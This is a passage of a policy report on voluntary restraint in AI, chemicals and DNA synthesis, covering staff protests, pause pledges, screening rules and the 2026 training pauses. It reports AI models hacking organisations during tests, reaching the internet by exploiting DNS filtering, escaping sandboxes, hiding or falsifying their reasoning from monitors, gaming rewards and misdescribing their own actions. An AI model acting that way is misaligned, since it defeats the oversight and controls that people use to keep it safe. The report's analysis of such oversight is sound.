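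Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to staff concerns, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. The letter probably played only a small part in these steps, because a week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that was reason enough to stop and investigate.

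The letter did show how far the alarm had spread inside the companies. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a paper with Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier AI development. In 2023 such calls had come mostly from outside the companies.

### Google and Project Maven

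Staff can also act against their employer. The best-known success came in 2018 over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google employees learned that their company was contributing, about 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned.

In response to the protest, Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to ten billion dollars, far more than Maven, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

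Maven continued without Google, with Palantir among the contractors. Google later returned to military work and won a share of the Pentagon's next large cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

### How employers adapted

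Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that such victories have become rarer because companies have learned from them. Companies retaliate more against activists and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers. In April 2024, after employees held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

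Abdalla searched US newspapers up to March 2025 and found reports of 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Anonymous leaks made up 22 per cent, as did petitions and other passive internal protests. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that a crackdown on protest may be one cause, but acknowledges that newspapers may have reported fewer of the actions. The tally doesn't cover the results of the actions, so the claim that workers now win less often rests on comparing a few prominent cases. Most staff activism was not an attempt to contain a technology. Only 14 per cent of the actions concerned war or Palestine, whereas 28 per cent concerned pay, benefits and employment status.

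In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated, and he was back within days. This was the strongest show of staff power at a frontier AI company. A company that could lose nearly all its researchers at once will give way, but no group of staff has yet made a comparable threat to stop a model.

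### The resignations of autumn 2026

In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported several departures, including that of an Anthropic researcher who planned to write poetry, among other things.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He had worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. When he quit on 8 September, he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with him while still working at the company.

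Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. AI companies have sometimes stressed the dangers of their technology, and Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, and giving up his equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though it cannot show that he was right.

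Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic responded that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate the release of powerful models, which broadly overlapped with what Coxon wanted.

David Robinson left OpenAI with a different complaint. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error and that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports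 that he wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He thought new legislation alone would not be enough because the problem was cultural.

That month *New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), summarises their reasons, which ranged from loss of control to military contracts. They had known about the risks when they joined, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders. Staff described managers who listened carefully, promised to change and then did not. People who left could also lose equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage the company.

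Researchers who want to restrain a company give up whatever influence they had inside it when they resign. Their departure can also create a competitor. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and presented their new company as the more safety-minded one, and it now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. One of the two main problems was that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, also makes models better at cheating to obtain the reward. The other was that researchers who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning were finding that the most advanced models sometimes hid that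 reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how widespread the fear was. But neither company dismissed it. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model, though it gave the need for more security as the reason, not pressure from staff.

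One option under debate was to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would restrict deployment but not development, and Mills points out that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

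### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the report seriously but rejected its emphasis on power. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) calls "powerful" a vague word. He cares more about whether anyone can control the models and whether companies give them free access to the internet. He argues that a system with that access is dangerous if it lacks the common sense to avoid doing harm, however clever it is. He wants independent scientific panels to review models much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, instead of leaving the decision to chief executives with large financial interests.

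Others have objected to the whole subject of runaway AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models, answered the 2023 letter within days. They said its drafters focused on imaginary "digital minds" and neglected the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted AI builders to be transparent and accountable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the pause because he thought systems like GPT-4 were nowhere near human intelligence. He accepted regulation of products but not of research.

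LeCun's point about GPT-4 has little bearing on the much stronger models of 2026. His distinction between products and research is harder to dismiss, because most harm reaches the public through products. But it fits poorly when a model does damage during a test, before there is any product. Marcus's argument fits the Hugging Face hack better, and it leads to a different remedy from the one in the staff letter. If the problem is uncontrolled access, companies could disconnect their agents now, without an international agreement on the pace of research.

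### Why 1974 is hard to repeat

The biologists of 1974 worked in a small field where a few eminent people could speak for nearly everyone. Well over a thousand frontier AI employees signed the July letter, but they could not commit their colleagues, let alone developers in China.

Most of the biologists also worked at universities, where a shared delay set each of them back about equally. AI researchers work for competing firms, and many own equity whose value depends on their firm staying ahead. Biology has since moved in this direction too. Blue and Hogan describe a follow-up meeting in 2000 where many of the original Asilomar organisers joined lawyers, ethicists and officials to discuss whether the model still worked. The participants agreed that it did not, because opinions had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves.

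AI research also lacks a gatekeeper. Breit could work through journal editors, and the NIH through its grants. A frontier AI company can train a model without publishing a paper or applying for a grant. Its money comes from investors and customers, who mostly want the next model sooner.

Finally, the biologists could name the experiments that worried them and continue with the rest of their work. AI researchers disagree about whether to fear extinction, careless agents or the companies themselves. "More powerful than GPT-4" was a stand-in for danger, and pausing work on such systems would have stopped the frontier companies' main business.

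### What the researchers achieved

The clearest results came from narrow demands. OpenAI delayed one release, and Google left one military project and stayed out of weapons work for several years. We can't confidently credit the broad letters with stopping any training run, though the staff letter may have helped bring about the pauses of 2026.

Even the narrow successes had limited effects, because Palantir worked on Maven and students copied GPT-2. These successes changed who did the work, or when, more than whether it happened. In 2023 the frontier companies did not agree to pause, and a pause without them would have had no effect.

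Restraint also cost companies fairly little money at the start. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its language models in 2019, and Google could afford to lose the Maven contract. Google dropped its pledge when military contracts and AI leadership became more valuable. Some individual researchers have given up more relative to their means, as Coxon did with his equity, but his employer could train the next model without his consent.

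## Voluntary industry codes in chemicals and DNA synthesis

A company's managers decide what it makes and who may buy it, though employees can petition them. When companies across an industry face the same danger, they sometimes write a shared code of conduct so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. Chemical makers did this in the 1980s, and companies that make DNA to order did it in 2009.

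### What members of Responsible Care promised

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Canada's chemical trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the code in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

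Members accepted guiding principles, such as answering the public's concerns about chemicals and putting safety first when planning products and plants. Six more detailed codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), distribution, workers' health, and the safe use of products by customers. Together the codes listed about a hundred management practices, but they did not set emission limits or require anyone to stop making a chemical.

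For the first decade or so, each member company rated its own progress on each practice and reported the results yearly to the association, which did not publish individual firms' scores. From the mid-1990s, members could choose to have outsiders review their management systems. The association could expel a company, though it had no record of doing so for breaking the code.

### Did members pollute less?

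Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care code in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only a small minority of the firms had joined Responsible Care.

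King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and added up each facility's releases. To avoid penalizing large factories for their size, they compared each total with what a regression predicted for a facility of that size in the same line of business. They averaged the differences between actual and predicted releases to score each firm, then examined which firms had joined and how the scores changed over time.

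Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the code. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Emissions fell across the industry during these years, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the code had not caused.

The study has limits. Factories estimate their own releases for the register, and small ones don't report. Members may have influenced non-members, perhaps by sharing methods or by raising what neighbours and regulators expected of everyone, in which case the study would understate the code's benefit. The study looked only at routine emissions, while the code also covered other dangers, including accidental releases like the one that killed people in Bhopal.

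Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two later studies in 2013, one on pollution and one on accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the fact that firms choose whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the code. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, however, found that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, or 69 per cent.

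That effect is surprisingly large for a code that nobody enforced, and accidents are rare enough to make estimates fragile. The direction is plausible, though, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, so managers have their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. They have less reason to cut routine emissions, because doing so mostly benefits other people.

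### Why a label attracts the wrong firms

A code gives its members a shared reputation. Michael Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. A member can benefit from this protection whether or not it keeps its promises.

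Suppose keeping the promises costs a firm c, outsiders catch a cheat with probability d, and being caught costs the firm s. Honest and dishonest members both get the label, so its value doesn't affect the choice, and a firm that cares only about money complies when c < ds. If nobody checks, d is zero and a firm always saves money by cheating. The firms with the most to clean up face the highest c and often have the worst reputations to repair, so they have the strongest reason to join and do nothing. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, also hurts the honest members, because the public eventually learns that the label means little.

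This fits King and Lenox's findings, but they could not observe managers' motives. Dirtier firms might have joined because they sincerely wanted help, then found improvement harder than they expected. Either way, the public could not use membership to tell which plants were cleaner.

### Certification and inspection

In 2002 the American association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, decided to require its members to be certified by independent auditors, and it phased in the requirement over the following years. The main studies of Responsible Care cover only earlier years, so their results apply to the version in which companies graded themselves.

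Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, suggests that outside audits can help. A facility needs one to earn its certificate. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified American facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. They call the audits a weak sword because companies need not publish the results. The comparison can't isolate the effect of auditing, because ISO 14001 differs from Responsible Care in other ways and its members also choose to join.

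Government inspectors also seem to matter. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had been explicitly threatened with punishment when they made the promise, perhaps because the threat led firms to promise just to be left alone. Companies with a poor record were the least likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement enforcement but can't replace it.

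### Why DNA makers began to screen

A DNA synthesis company receives a genetic sequence from a customer, assembles the physical molecule and ships it. Researchers use the service to save months of laboratory work. The danger is that someone could obtain parts of a pathogen without access to a sample.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the first precautions to 2002, when scientists announced that they had chemically synthesized poliovirus. Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, describes two more shocks. In 2005 a team reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. In 2006 *Guardian* reporters ordered fragments of smallpox DNA from commercial suppliers, none of which flagged the orders. Smallpox now exists only in guarded installations, but the reporters had shown that guarding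 samples might not be enough to contain it.

The reporters had also approached Randy Rettberg, president of iGEM, which maintains a registry of standard biological parts. He was suspicious but did nothing. Rettberg has since said he would now report such a request to the FBI. Oye argues that if he had done so in 2006, the story would have lost its main point, the industry would have lost its motive to act, and the world would be less safe. Oye probably gives one newspaper article too much credit. According to Epstein and colleagues, private groups were already developing screening software in the mid-2000s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* notes that the US government's biosecurity advisory board also recommended in 2006 that policymakers focus on the point where customers order DNA.

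DNA synthesis companies began screening in the late 2000s for reasons that included the risk itself, their reputations and the prospect of regulation. Loke adds that American laws and official reports after the anthrax letters of 2001 had made further regulation seem likely, an example of the shadow of hierarchy. He gives equal weight to pressure from customers. Large pharmaceutical companies bought a lot of DNA and pressed their suppliers to screen both orders and buyers, because they were better known than the suppliers and had more to fear from the public and regulators if something went wrong.

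### Two rival standards

Screening software compares each order with databases of pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to fill the order. This review takes skilled staff and time, and in 2009 the industry split over how much of it to require.

The legal scholar Stephen Maurer, who worked with some of the companies, has described the dispute. The International Association Synthetic Biology, a mostly German group, was drafting a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, the American firm DNA2.0 and the German firm GENEART, proposed a quicker and cheaper alternative that relied on automatic comparison with a fixed list. This cheaper standard, backed by market leaders, could easily have won, but the association adopted its own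 code that November. The large manufacturers, by then five of them, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with a protocol that also included expert review.

Customers help to explain why the rivalry did not end with the cheapest standard. Suppliers that wanted large pharmaceutical contracts had to satisfy buyers who cared about screening, so weak rules could cost them money. Four companies also controlled 80 per cent of the market, according to Loke, so a few large buyers were dealing with a few large sellers.

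The consortium's protocol restricted who could buy as well as what they could buy. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* explains that members would supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. The members' common rules also made it harder for a customer refused by one member to buy from another.

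### The suppliers outside the consortium

The consortium has since grown to 36 companies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that they hold about 80 per cent of the global market. Companies with more than 5 million dollars a year in gene synthesis revenue can become voting members, and smaller firms can join without a vote. Some non-members also screen, since anyone may follow the protocol.

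Market share differs from the share of suppliers, however. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 goal of having more than 80 per cent of companies screen both orders and customers. Counting companies makes sense because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one willing seller, which might be a very small company.

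DNA sellers that skip screening have an economic advantage. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening requires staff, delays orders and occasionally loses sales. A competitor that doesn't screen may win the order, he says. Free software has lowered part of the cost, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out, but somebody still has to investigate the customer. Because the price of DNA has fallen steeply, an hour of expert time is now a larger share of a typical order's value.

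Pharmaceutical buyers could not solve this problem, because a supplier that sells to price-conscious laboratories may never want pharmaceutical customers. One government could not solve it alone either. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and warns that customers could order from wherever the rules are loosest. The International Organization for Standardization published a screening standard in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

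### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US government began by copying the industry. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009, in the same month that the companies settled their standards, and issued the final version in 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and Loke found it weaker than either private standard. Companies that already met a private standard could comply without changing anything, and the rest were free to ignore it.

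HHS revised the guidance in 2023 to recommend that makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, also check sequences and customers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy first tried to make screening mandatory with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from providers that screened, but the providers confirmed their own compliance.

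In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for enforcement and for steps to reach buyers without federal money, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress for a law, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

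The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

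- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a sequence) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards and test the tools and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

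The government is using its position as a large customer, much as the pharmaceutical companies did, but with inspectors and penalties. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. The drafters wrote that agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but gave them no means of enforcing it. A supplier with both kinds of customer will probably find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little more reason to screen than before.

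Other scientists quoted by 王 see further gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds important wording vague and thinks the length threshold leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in use, since the policy applies only to new ones, and about ways of engineering pathogens without synthetic DNA. Screening also needs upkeep. Researchers have found gaps in the software, which its makers then fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Yet NIST has no guaranteed money for its role, and a later president could rewrite the policy.

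Only Congress can extend the duty to every American supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to do so in January 2026, and the House has its own, but neither had become law when the White House acted.

### Judging the two codes

Responsible Care asked companies to manage dangerous work better but did not stop any particular product or process, which makes it a weak form of containment at most. DNA makers limit sales of certain sequences to customers with a legitimate use for them, though they do not restrict the underlying research.

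Responsible Care has run in the United States since 1988 and the consortium's protocol since 2009, so both codes have lasted far longer than the scientists' moratoria. It surely helped that neither required its members to give up their main business. But a code's long survival is little evidence that it works, and there was no sign during Responsible Care's first decade that members polluted less than non-members.

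Holdouts matter more in DNA synthesis than in chemicals. A chemical company outside Responsible Care endangers mainly its own workers and neighbours, and its emissions don't undo a member's improvements. If suppliers with four-fifths of the DNA market screen their orders, casual misuse becomes harder, but a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Certification may even help that buyer, because a list of approved suppliers shows which ones nobody has checked. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers screen, but honest buyers need to know whom they can use.

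Much of the progress in chemicals would have happened anyway. A 1986 law created the public emissions register, and federal process safety rules followed in 1992. These applied to members and non-members alike, and pollution fell in both groups. The fall in accidents is the best evidence that the code itself had an effect. Without the consortium, the large DNA manufacturers might each still have screened to please their pharmaceutical customers, but they would probably have used different and sometimes weaker rules, as the 2009 dispute suggests. Nobody knows whether screening has prevented an attack.

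Chemical companies that graded their own compliance could avoid the cost of the code without leaving it, so their continued membership proves little about their commitment. DNA companies, by contrast, kept paying for screening while cheaper competitors took some of the orders, including during the 15 months when the White House was past its own deadline. They also asked Congress to make their rivals pay for screening, in a letter also signed by the chief executives of AI companies, whose own safety policies are largely voluntary. The DNA companies' request was partly self-interested, since a rule that binds everyone removes a competitor's advantage, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for inspections.

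## AI companies' pause pledges and pauses, 2023 to 2026

Several AI companies' safety policies contained a conditional pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if a specified danger appeared before specified safeguards existed. Anthropic weakened its pledge, the best known of these, in February 2026. A few months later AI companies began to pause anyway, usually because a model had done something alarming.

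### How a conditional pause pledge works

The pledge sets a capability threshold, such as a model being able to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It also names a safeguard that must be in place by the time a model reaches that threshold, such as security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that anyone would need to run a copy). The company tests its models for signs of the capability. If the tests find it and the safeguard isn't ready, the company stops until it is.

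People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could all support a pause pledge. Those who thought dangerous models were decades away could expect the pledge to restrict companies very little until then, and those who expected them soon would get a pause at the right moment. But the company designs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the pledge.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that set laboratory precautions for dangerous microbes. It committed to pausing if a model reached the next level before the matching precautions were ready. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic activated them and released the model without pausing.

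OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Since a revision in April 2025, a model rated High for a type of danger needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three types the company tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

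In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. On paper this was a pause pledge for much of the industry, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the text didn't provide for an inspector or penalties.

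Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to stop even if others continued. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. On this view, if only careful developers paused, careless ones would build the most advanced AI.

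Critics could answer that a pledge matters most when a rival is close, because a company with a comfortable lead can easily wait without one. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is sound up to a point, but the company already knew it would have competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

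### OpenAI's halted training and shelved model

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. It also extended its monitoring of the most capable models, which required an estimated extra computing power of about 20 per cent of what those models used.

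A much smaller incident led to the next pause. On 20 September a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It had no permission to use the internet, but it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's report. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

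OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, with code and hints from researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the flaws let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. It announced the restart more than three weeks later.

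Outsiders could confirm little of this, and OpenAI itself judged that training could safely resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot study earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two groups found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

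In between, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

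OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed its model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Outsiders can see a cancelled release more easily than a training pause, because customers know whether they have the model. But customers still depended on OpenAI to tell them why 6.1 had failed and whether 6.2 had solved the problem.

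### Anthropic's delays

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. The rest of its training could continue, and here too the public had only the company's word for what had stopped.

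Anthropic's delay, made public in the autumn, was more ambitious because no accident had forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better security around the weights and better alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the work wasn't good enough by January.

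UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also paused new general releases until it could detect misuse better, and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company postponed internal use of one frontier model.

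It is unclear how anyone outside Anthropic could verify that the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody else saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had recently finished one round of pretraining and would spend the delay refining the result, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay.

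Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October is somewhat better evidence. In it, as Tech Trenches also reports, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did move a date. The prospectus doesn't show how much other work continued or whether the original schedule was realistic.

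Anthropic also adopted a rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Staff are supposed to use the two weeks to study the model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and the same research can serve both safety and capabilities. A better way to detect a model's mistakes, for instance, also helps researchers train a more capable one.

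### The two essays

Amodei explained the reasoning behind these steps in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, made three proposals. AI companies should admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry should govern the pace of AI together. The United States should seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

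Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to legislation on 30 November. By then the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, had also endorsed independent assessment. Amodei compared AI with aviation and medicines, where one reckless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well. Fuller accounts of his five principles appear in Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026):

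1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the power to block a release or internal use.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
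4. A new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to make later models more capable, with a narrow exemption for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could stop the training or use of extremely capable models that failed to meet safety standards.

Amodei likens the fourth principle to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. The wait limits how often one model can help build the next. If each model helped build its successor, Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow at most about 26 successive models a year, and the proposed law would allow four to six. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. At the current rate of progress, a 14-day wait is a minor inconvenience, but 60 to 90 days would already matter to a company that releases several frontier models a year. Either wait would matter far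 more if AI systems began to produce successors within weeks. People and older models could still do research during the wait.

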